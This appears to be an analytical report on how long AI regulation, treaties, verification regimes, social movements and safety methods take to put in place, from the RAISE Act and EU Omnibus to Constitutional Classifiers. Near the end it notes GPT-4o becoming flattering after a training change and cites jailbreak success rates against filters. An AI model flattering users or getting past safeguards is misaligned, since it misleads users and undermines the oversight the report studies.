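Besides postponing rules, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the Council. The ban applied from December 2026, so the EU went from a proposal to a new binding prohibition in under 13 months. However, few people would publicly defend such systems, and a limit on frontier training would face much stronger opposition.

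### Finding people to enforce the law

New York has built the office that will enforce its RAISE Act almost from nothing. The office's first full-time employee, a deputy director, was announced on 21 September 2026, nine months after Governor Hochul signed the act and about three months before enforcement begins (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

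Large developers will have to send the office a risk assessment every quarter. METR's study of Anthropic, which took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, gives an idea of the work involved in checking one properly. Examining five companies in that depth once a year would need:

5 × 2.5 × (11 ÷ 52) ≈ 2.6 full-time staff

Doing it every quarter would take about eleven people. That is a small office by government standards, but few people have the right skills, and AI companies pay them far more than a state can.

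California avoided having to set up a new regulator by giving the work to existing agencies. SB 1047 first proposed a new one, the Frontier Model Division, but the bill's sponsor dropped the division in August 2024 on the advice of industry (Bustamante 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). SB 53 sends incident reports to the state's emergency office and leaves penalties to the attorney general, which helps explain how its duties could begin 94 days after it was signed. An existing agency can start at once, though its staff may know little about AI.

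The EU fell behind schedule on its AI Act even though the Commission set up its AI Office at the beginning of 2024, before the final vote. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, over two months late, and that final guidance on reporting serious incidents, due in August 2025, had not appeared a year later. Every member state was supposed to name its supervisors by 2 August 2025, but by summer 2026 only a handful had notified the Commission of their contact points. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months after the first text of the Act.

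### The bills that fail

All these durations except SB 1047's come from enacted laws. A failed bill has no time to enactment, so an average of enacted laws makes legislation look faster and more reliable than it is.

Many bills never become law. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) reports that dozens of bills ran out of time when the session ended, including several on AI that had come close to passing. The California Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2024) shows that the Senate passed 659 of the 891 bills (74%) its members introduced in the first year of the session. Those bills still had to pass the Assembly and go to the governor. SB 1047 passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it. In the US Congress, only about 2% of bills become law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that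 dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September 2026.

A planner can allow for failure by treating each year's session as a separate attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of having a law after *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose successful bills take nine months and *p*, the chance that a bill passes in each yearly session, is 25%. The chance of having a law is then 25% after one year, 44% after two and 58% after three, so it doesn't pass 50% until the third session. Someone who studied only the successful bills would plan on nine months. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. This makes it too pessimistic when a failed bill makes the next one easier to pass, as SB 1047 did for SB 53, and too optimistic when the same opponent can block every attempt.

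### What could pass in the United States in 2027

The Congress that meets in January 2027 has Democratic majorities in both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that the election could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Unpassed bills from the old Congress expire, so sponsors have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

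Getting the president's signature is the greater obstacle. Donald Trump has called worst-case AI scenarios a "hoax", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A majority can hold hearings and demand documents without him, which could produce evidence within months, but neither would impose any duty on companies.

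One of two plausible ways around a veto is a trade, because the White House wants to stop states from regulating AI separately and many Democrats want federal safety duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Depending on its final scope, the law could suspend the New York and Illinois duties soon after they begin and leave companies with fewer obligations while federal agencies write their own rules.

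Congress could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than sixty years. Presidents are reluctant to veto the bill, but they usually sign it in December, so any AI duties in the 2027 bill would probably begin in 2028 or later.

Executive action is much faster than passing laws or treaties. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department published export controls on advanced chips, and the main parts took effect within two weeks. A year later President Biden signed an order that used a wartime production law to make AI developers report on their most powerful models within 90 days. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it. An executive order needs only the president's agreement, and Trump currently opposes regulation.

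States can act without federal consent, and three enacted frontier-safety laws in a little over nine months. The duties these laws impose usually start on 1 January of a later year, though California can put a law into effect immediately with a two-thirds vote. A federal order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some duties could be delayed even after they become law.

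The probabilities below are rough judgements that assume no major AI disaster in 2027.

| Route | Approved in 2027 | Duties bind in 2027 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law limiting how capable a model companies may train | Under 5% | About 1% | The president is opposed, and no such bill has broad support |
| Federal law making frontier developers disclose or report risks | 20% | 5% | Both parties could gain from a trade over state laws, but it would come late in the year |
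| Executive order requiring reports or tests | 30% | 25% | It needs no vote and can use existing agencies, but the president would have to change course |
| Another state frontier-safety law | 75% | 15% | Three states offer a text to copy, but start dates tend to fall in the following January |

The two columns differ most for state laws. A campaigner who wants a state law signed in 2027 has a good chance of succeeding, but someone who needs a company to change its behavior before 2028 would probably do better to focus on existing laws.

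### Emergency laws

After a shock, Congress can act within days.

| Law | Shock | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 18 September 2001 | 7 |
| CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion relief package | National COVID-19 emergency, declared 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 |
| Bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
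| USA PATRIOT Act, on surveillance and policing | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |

In each case, almost everyone accepted that something terrible was happening and that the government had to respond. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 to 0 and the PATRIOT Act by 98 to 1. Public pressure made it risky for politicians to delay.

Much of the text also existed beforehand. Some of the powers in the PATRIOT Act had been on the Justice Department's list for years, and the department had a draft ready within about a week of the attacks. In April 2008, five months before the crash, Treasury officials had written a plan for rescuing the banks called "break the glass". Congress passed the CARES Act using the number of an unrelated 2019 tax bill, as Illinois did with its bill on loans. The relief money went out through existing benefit systems and commercial banks, so nobody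 had to set up a new agency first.

Passing these laws quickly caused problems. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that fraudsters may have taken more than $200 billion of its pandemic loans and grants, at least 17% of the total. The National Security Agency relied on a vague section of the PATRIOT Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had never allowed this. The 2001 military authorisation had an operative passage of about 60 words and no expiry date, and presidents were still using it two decades later against groups that didn't exist when Congress voted.

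These laws mostly gave money or powers to existing institutions. Regulation took longer, even in the same crises. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration 69 days after the 2001 attacks, and the agency needed another year to hire and train enough staff to take over airport screening. The Dodd–Frank Act, the main financial reform after the 2008 crash, became law 674 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules.

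An emergency AI law would probably follow the same pattern. Congress could let the Commerce Department order a company to stop a training run, and the department might be able to use that power within weeks if somebody had already drafted the law. Setting up a new inspectorate with technical staff would take more than a year.

AI may not produce the kind of shock that makes Congress act quickly, though. After the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators took about as long to publish their findings as Congress took to pass the PATRIOT Act. In September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, but Congress remained stalled. An incident that kills many people might change this, but waiting for one is a poor plan because the first incident bad enough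 to make Congress act could come after the point of no return.

### How long treaties take

A treaty requires steps that a national law doesn't. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and then each one has to ratify it under its own constitution. In the United States, ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

| Treaty | Formal talks or first draft | Signed | In force | Months to signature | Months from signature to force |
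|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 34.5 | 20 |
| Montreal Protocol, on gases that destroy ozone | December 1986 | 16 Sep 1987 | 1 Jan 1989 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons | May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 10.5 | 10 |

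The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began discussing a nuclear test ban in 1958 and agreed on the Partial Test Ban in 1963. People who believe that treaties can be quick often cite this treaty, whose final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced an initialled text ten days later. The earlier talks had got stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes without visiting the site. By 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

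Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty broke a deadlock over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water on its own, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. This suggests that negotiators in a hurry to regulate AI will restrict the activities they can already monitor, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

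Preparation for the Montreal Protocol was more useful. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, and by 1985 governments had signed a framework convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits. They therefore already had a forum for negotiations when scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole that year. A small number of companies made most of the gases and had begun to look for substitutes. Even so, the first limits did not apply until July 1989, 31 months after formal talks began and 15 years after the warning.

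New START was quick partly because the two countries had inspected each other's missiles under an earlier treaty and could adapt those procedures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements until later, giving countries up to 18 months from the start of talks to conclude a separate inspection agreement. Inspectors then concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

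Completed treaties, like enacted laws, are a biased sample because they leave out the attempts that failed or stalled. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed. Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons and still have no treaty. A table of completed treaties can show how fast governments move once they are willing to agree, but there is no upper limit on how long it takes them to reach that point.

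### What an AI agreement would have to check

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would be worth little unless each side expected to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full example treaty based on tracking these chips and how people use them. A ready draft could save months of negotiation, though by the paper's own account verification might leak sensitive information.

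The simplest method is to send international inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, says in its *Summary* (2026) that they could count chips in data centres, look for tampering and install cameras. Current technology would allow this almost immediately. If there were 300 large data centres and one team needed a week to count the chips in each, 20 teams would finish in 15 weeks. Recruiting those teams and persuading two rival governments to let them in would take longer.

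Counting chips shows how much computing power a country has, but not whether a data centre is running a permitted chatbot or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors could attach network taps, which record the data passing between machines. A separate, secure cluster could then repeat a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. Both countries would have to trust the equipment and ensure that it couldn't be used to steal their models.

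Chips could also report their own location or restrict their own use, but manufacturers would have to redesign them or add hardware to existing ones. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, chips made after a redesign would supply half of it one year after their release and three-quarters after two years. Designing and producing them would take additional time before that. The older chips would still need guards, seals or retrofits.

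In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The technology needed to check compliance without mutual trust would take one to two years to develop, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). This is the main published estimate of that development time. The verification plan aims to track 98.5% of chips and assumes it would take about ten years before anyone could build computing power that nobody can track.

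That target would still leave 1.5% of chips unaccounted for, or 150,000 of every 10 million. xAI's Colossus data centre, one of the world's largest when it opened in 2024, began with 100,000. A cheat who gathered all the missing chips in one place could run a serious project, though a much smaller one than the declared companies could. The agreement would depend on a hidden project of this size progressing slowly enough for the other side to find it.

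One to two years is probably optimistic as a forecast from today, because it covers only development after a well-funded effort exists. A system that could handle the most sensitive work in thousands of data centres might take several years. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that workshop participants were still deciding on roadmaps for small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that near-term research and policy could lower the cost and security risk of a later agreement. It argues that detailed limits on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would be harder to achieve, because the political obstacles are severe.

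The political part of the schedule is even less certain. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan has an alarmed president quickly compel the AI companies, reorganise their computing power and bind the country to a decade-long regime. The record of treaties supports this criticism. The scenario's 2029 date for the deal is also a problem, because its authors' later forecasts put a Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2027. They say they want something like the plan soon and chose 2029 only to make the story concrete.

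Doing the work in parallel would save the most time. Suppose talks and ratification take ten months each, about as long as they did for New START, and the verification system takes 18 months to build:

one after another: 10 + 10 + 18 = 38 months

in parallel: the longer of (10 + 10) and 18 = 20 months

If the president made an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's consent, and relied on human inspectors at first, the total time could fall to about a year. A later president could easily abandon such an agreement, and it would initially cover little more than chip counts. Every estimate starts from the date both governments decide to negotiate seriously.

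Engineers can work on verification before that decision is made. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites two Cold War precedents. In 1959, during the deadlock over a test ban, the United States began Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Its first satellites launched in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban took effect. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, stalled since 1974 largely because the Americans doubted they could verify it, came into force two years after the experiment.

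The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its existing dialogue with China to prepare AI verification measures now. Testing network taps on one cooperative data centre would commit neither country to a limit. If the tests began in early 2027 and took 18 months, a system could be ready by mid-2028, even if the governments agreed to negotiate only a few months earlier.

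## How long it takes to build a social movement

Limiting frontier AI by law or treaty requires politicians who want to do it. A social movement can change what politicians want, but some of the best-known movements took most of a decade to get a major result.

### Four stages

A movement that wants a new policy has to build a core of organisers, make a large part of the public aware of the problem, turn that awareness into organised pressure, and get a government to act. The stages overlap, but each takes time for its own reasons.

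The core group has to agree on a demand and raise enough money to pay some people to work full time. Recruitment is slow because it depends on trust. James Lawson, who led the lunch-counter sit-ins in Nashville during the civil rights movement, spent months visiting people at home and listening to them before he planned an action, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

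News coverage can make millions of people aware of a problem within weeks, but most of them will do nothing about it. Pressure on politicians comes from people who vote on the issue, join a strike or boycott, or keep calling their representative's office. Organising them takes local groups, membership lists and experienced staff.

Even a strong movement may then have to wait for an election if it can't persuade President Trump, whose successor takes office in January 2029. The equal mixture of the three arrival scenarios puts the chance that superintelligence will have arrived by then at more than one in three.

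### The record of mass campaigns

The best-known data on mass campaigns come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They included only sustained campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that were trying to overthrow a government, secede or end a foreign occupation. Chenoweth told Spencer (2013), in *Civil Resistance Beats Violence*, that a single protest by 400,000 people would not count.

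*How Can We Know When Popular Movements Are Winning* (Chenoweth, 2016) reports that the average nonviolent campaign lasted about three years. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns achieved their goal within a year of their peak, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

A later study measured speed directly, using 381 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* reports that 30% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded within a year and 51% within three. Of those that had not succeeded in the first year, only about 30% succeeded in the next two (21 ÷ 70).

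These figures leave out much of the build-up, because a campaign enters the data only once it is large and active. Ilker Kalin, who led the later study, suggests that activists may do better to gather broad support before they begin visible action. A movement that followed this advice, preparing for five years and protesting for one, would appear in the data as a one-year campaign.

Chenoweth also found that campaigns almost never failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part in a single peak event. In the United States, that would be nearly 12 million people. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth imagines a group that size refusing to cooperate for nine to 18 months, which would demand far more of participants than one large march.

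The 3.5% figure is neither a guarantee nor a minimum. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) notes that a movement in Bahrain failed after more than 6% of the population took part, and that most successful movements never reached 3.5%. The movements in the data also grew before anyone was aiming for the threshold, and their size reflected training and organisation that a crowd assembled quickly online may lack. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, and Chenoweth thinks that relying too much on street protest is one cause.

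These findings are hard to apply to AI because the campaigns set out to change regimes rather than regulate a technology. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, reports Chenoweth's warning that the rule may not hold for other kinds of reform. A dictator can fall when soldiers refuse orders, but the people AI companies depend on to train a model are their researchers. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July showed some dissent within that group, though a signed statement disrupts a company much less than a strike would. Passing an AI law is a smaller concession for a government than giving up power, however, so a campaign for one might need far fewer people.

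### Evidence from policy campaigns

A study of lobbying in Washington comes closer to the problem facing AI campaigners. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists picked 98 policy issues at random from those with active lobbyists and followed each for four years. Derewicz, in *In the lobbies of congress, money matters*, describes the results:

- Policy changed on about 40% of the issues, and 70% of the changes were substantial.
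- Bills on 47 of the issues never reached a vote on the floor of the House or Senate.
- The side with more money and lobbyists won only about half the time.
- Lobbyists on the winning side shared the president's view about 78% of the time.

About 30% of the issues changed in the first two years, and only about 14% of the rest changed in the next two. In two-thirds of the cases, advocates had been at work for at least two years when the study began. The Progressive Policy Institute describes the pattern as years of stalemate followed by sudden change. According to a Cato Institute review, one reason for the stalemate is that policymakers hear far more demands for change than they can consider.

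This sample is more useful for planning than a list of famous movements because it includes failures, but most of the issues were obscure and few involved mass protest. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, spent six months examining whether the findings on regime change apply to campaigns with narrower goals, as its staff explain in Waging Nonviolence. Climate Advocacy Lab's *What determines the success of movements today* lists the group's main factors for success as nonviolence, size and a favourable political context, which includes luck. Organisers have little control over the context, and it may be much of the reason some campaigns take three years and others take ten.

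Few people have studied movements against a technology. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) looks at six cases, but Harrison spent only two to four hours on each and had taken part in AI protests himself. A more detailed essay, *Go Mobilize*, examines European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973, and for the next 23 years the public and politicians paid little attention. Shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, and the EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and 2004.

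The campaign against GM crops took about two years to stop new approvals, which makes it the most encouraging precedent for AI campaigners. But shoppers could refuse to buy GM food, and supermarkets responded by removing it from their own brands. Customers cannot block a training run this way, because it happens before they have a product to refuse.

### From *Silent Spring* to the EPA

Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a book about the harm pesticides do, in September 1962. The book made pollution a national issue, and over the next few years scientists and lawyers formed new groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967. Gallup found that the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the three problems they most wanted the government to tackle rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970.

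Events moved much faster after January 1969, when an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California. Senator Gaylord Nelson visited the area that summer and in September proposed a national day of teaching about the environment. About 20 million people, a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. President Nixon proposed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in July, and it opened on 2 December.

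The movement deserves much of the credit, but people often give Earth Day too much of it. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, four months before Earth Day. Nixon had already appointed a council on reorganising the government, and it recommended a separate environmental agency. He was not an environmentalist, but he expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie, a leading advocate of pollution laws, in the 1972 election. Public concern gave both men a reason to compete over the issue. Without it, Nixon might still have reorganised the government, but he would have had little reason to make pollution a central part of his plans.

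### From the nuclear freeze to the missile treaty

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, circulated a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal, known as the nuclear freeze, was simple enough to put on a ballot. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that voted on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983.

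The Senate rejected the proposed nuclear freeze in October 1983, and a year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won re-election in 49 states. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in March 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on medium-range missiles also limit American missile defences, and that December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

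The freeze campaign's role in bringing about this treaty is much harder to establish. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the anti-nuclear movement a large share of the credit. Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, while huge crowds were protesting against them in Europe, and by 1984 he was speaking more about peace. Supporters of Reagan point out that the Soviet Union accepted the deal only after the United States had deployed the missiles the protesters opposed. Gorbachev's coming to power explains the timing better than either account. The movement probably made an agreement more attractive to American politicians, but it couldn't produce a willing Soviet leader. The treaty covered only one class of missile, so the campaign never got the freeze itself.

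| Movement | Build-up | Decisive phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 76 months, from *Silent Spring* to the oil spill | 22 months, from the spill to the EPA's opening | 98 months |
| Nuclear freeze | 83 months, from Forsberg's proposal to Gorbachev's concession | 9 months, from the concession to the treaty's signing | 92 months |

Counting from their start dates understates how long both movements took to build. The Sierra Club had existed since 1892, and many freeze organisers had earlier campaigned against nuclear tests or power stations. Looking only at the decisive phase would make it seem that a movement takes one or two years to build.

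### The AI movement so far

The public campaign to slow AI can reasonably be dated to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major company paused. Protest groups such as PauseAI started within months, but in their first two years their demonstrations usually drew dozens of people.

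In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until, among other conditions, there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. Tens of thousands of people signed. The Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, among others. Such a varied list helps raise awareness, but people who sign a statement don't have to do any further work.

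Some politicians have begun to discuss the demand. The House of Lords held two substantive debates on superintelligent AI in one month, according to The Spectator Australia. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, called for the UK to ban the development of superintelligent AI at home and then recruit other countries. In the United States, the AI Futures Project published its *AI 2040* plan in July 2026, knowing it faced a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

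On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The statement may have influenced that decision, but Amodei had been arguing for slower development before it came out.

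The movement is 44 months old, counting from the 2023 letter. At the same age, the environmental movement was almost four years from Earth Day, while the freeze campaign had filled Central Park, won a House vote and lost in the Senate. AI campaigners have drawn far smaller crowds than either movement did, but small advocacy groups and sympathetic legislators won the three state laws on frontier AI without mass pressure.

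If the AI movement took as long as the other two, its major result would come between November 2030 and May 2031. Under the equal mixture of scenarios, superintelligence is slightly more likely than not to arrive before then. Two cases are too few to predict much, and both movements succeeded at least partly, so a typical movement would probably take longer.

Alliances could shorten the time it takes to build a movement, as they did for the freeze campaign. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes protesters in London trying to unite people worried about AI's present effects with people worried about future catastrophe. One participant argued that both groups were right and needed each other to have any impact. But the members of a broad alliance may disagree about what to demand. For example, a law on chatbots for children would satisfy some of them without addressing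 superintelligence.

### Concern and priority

Many Americans are worried about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its October statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The Institute was campaigning for that view, so its poll calls for some caution. But the prediction-market question *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup* also cites a Gallup finding that only 12% of Americans in 2025 thought AI would do more good than harm.

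Very few people treat AI as a priority, though. When pollsters ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, answers about technology have stayed below 0.5% in total, compared with 14% for immigration and 9% for inflation, according to a comment on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*. Politicians lose little by ignoring a problem that worries most voters if hardly anyone bases their vote on it.

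The AI Futures Project expected this to change sooner. By August 2026 it considered public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds, the biggest predictive error in *AI 2027*. The survey it had chosen to measure salience showed no progress, but the forecasters thought AI had become much more salient over the past year and wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. They may have, since a survey question about the most important problem can miss an issue that has risen from tenth place to fourth in people's priorities.

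Forecasters on Metaculus expect 11.7% of Americans to name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028. That would be a more than twentyfold increase and would put AI among the leading issues. January 2028 is only two months before the median date for superintelligence in the fast scenario.

The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that AI is a growing but still limited concern for voters. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates in both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those supporting AI safety did well. Members of Congress who feared the industry's money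 now have less reason to, even if few voters chose them because of AI.

### Whether a shock can replace organising

A frightening AI incident may not replace years of organising, as some people hope it will. The Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire repeatedly, and a 1952 fire in Cleveland did more than $1.3 million of damage but got little national attention. Another fire there in June 1969 lasted about half an hour and did roughly $50,000 of damage, yet it became a national symbol of pollution. *Time* magazine illustrated its story about the 1969 fire with a photograph of the 1952 one. By 1969 the public cared about pollution, and organisations were ready to use the story.

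The GM campaign shows that the shock needn't involve the technology in question. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. GM soya arrived that autumn, when many Europeans no longer believed official assurances about food. Greenpeace and other groups already had the staff and members to turn that distrust into a campaign. In both cases the shock greatly shortened the awareness stage, but people who were already organised decided what to ask for.

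The AI incidents of 2026 had a much smaller effect. After the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government planned tougher rules, but the US Congress passed nothing. Amodei said that even Anthropic's delay in November wasn't a response to a particular incident. Midterm candidates mostly talked about jobs, bills and children rather than AI agents escaping human control.

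One explanation is that the incidents were too mild. They killed nobody, and most people noticed no effect on their own lives. Another is that no large organisation was ready to turn them into a demand that ordinary voters could understand and politicians could meet. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. If the incidents were too mild, a deadly one could produce a law within weeks, as the September 2001 attacks did without any movement behind them. But if the problem was a lack of organisation, even a deadly incident might lead only to a measure officials had already prepared, such as more money for cybersecurity.

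## How long safety research and its deployment take

Public pressure and laws can make companies use a safety method only after someone has invented it. Some methods went from first paper to product in four months, while others took more than four years. Nobody yet has a method they can be confident will work on a superintelligence.

### From first result to daily use

Researchers usually try a new safety method on a small model or an artificial problem. If it works, they test it on a large model, and engineers build it into training or add it to the finished product. Staff then have to watch for failures while people use the product.

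| Method | First result | Larger scale | In use | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017, on simulated robots and video games | September 2020, on summaries of text | January 2022, in OpenAI's standard language models | 55 |
| Finding readable features inside a model | October 2023, on a tiny language model | May 2024, on Claude 3 Sonnet | September 2025, in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | 23 |
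| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025, on a version of Claude | February 2025, in a public test | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | 4 |

Learning from human feedback turned text predictors into useful chatbots. In 2017 Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A model learned to predict the answers, and the robot practised until that model gave it a high score. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

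Applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to language took several years, partly because the language models of 2017 could hardly follow instructions. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original, which was more than 100 times larger. This gave the company a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, and ChatGPT followed ten months later.

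Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that read a user's prompts and the main model's replies, and block detailed help with things like chemical weapons. In Anthropic's tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% and used about 24% more computing power. The four months in the table leave out some earlier work. Before the paper came out, outsiders spent two months attacking a prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical until Anthropic improved it.

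Two things made this deployment quick. The classifiers were added around a finished model, so nobody had to retrain Claude. Anthropic had also promised to have stronger protections in place before it released a model that might help people make such weapons, which gave the engineers a deadline.

Problems can appear long after a method comes into use. In April 2025, nearly eight years after the robot paper, OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up ratings more weight in training GPT-4o. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. No laboratory test had caught the flattery, although some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

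These cases are all successes, so they make safety research look faster than it is. They also involved models whose answers people could still judge. Human feedback works less well when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, which is normal when a system is much smarter than its supervisors. For planning, a reasonable guess is four months for a filter that a company can add to a finished model, and two to five years for a new idea that requires changing how companies train or inspect their models.

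Even then, the method may be in use at only one company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. If the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, deployment is not complete until every developer has adopted the method.

### Work that more people can share

Researchers can do some of this work in parallel. Ten teams can attack ten versions of a filter, and a hundred experts can write test questions faster than ten can. Other steps have to happen in order. Researchers can't design a second experiment well until they have seen the result of the first. They can't test a method on next year's model until that model exists, and they can't find out how a safeguard fails in practice until it has been in use for a while.

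Suppose a programme needs *S* months of work that must happen in sequence, and *P* months of work that the present staff could share with newcomers. With *N* times as many people, it takes:

duration = *S* + *P* ÷ *N*

If *S* is 12 and *P* is 24, the programme takes 36 months with the present staff, 24 months with twice as many people and about 14 months with ten times as many. Hiring more people cannot bring it below 12 months. The formula slightly underestimates the time needed, because new people need training and large groups spend more time coordinating.

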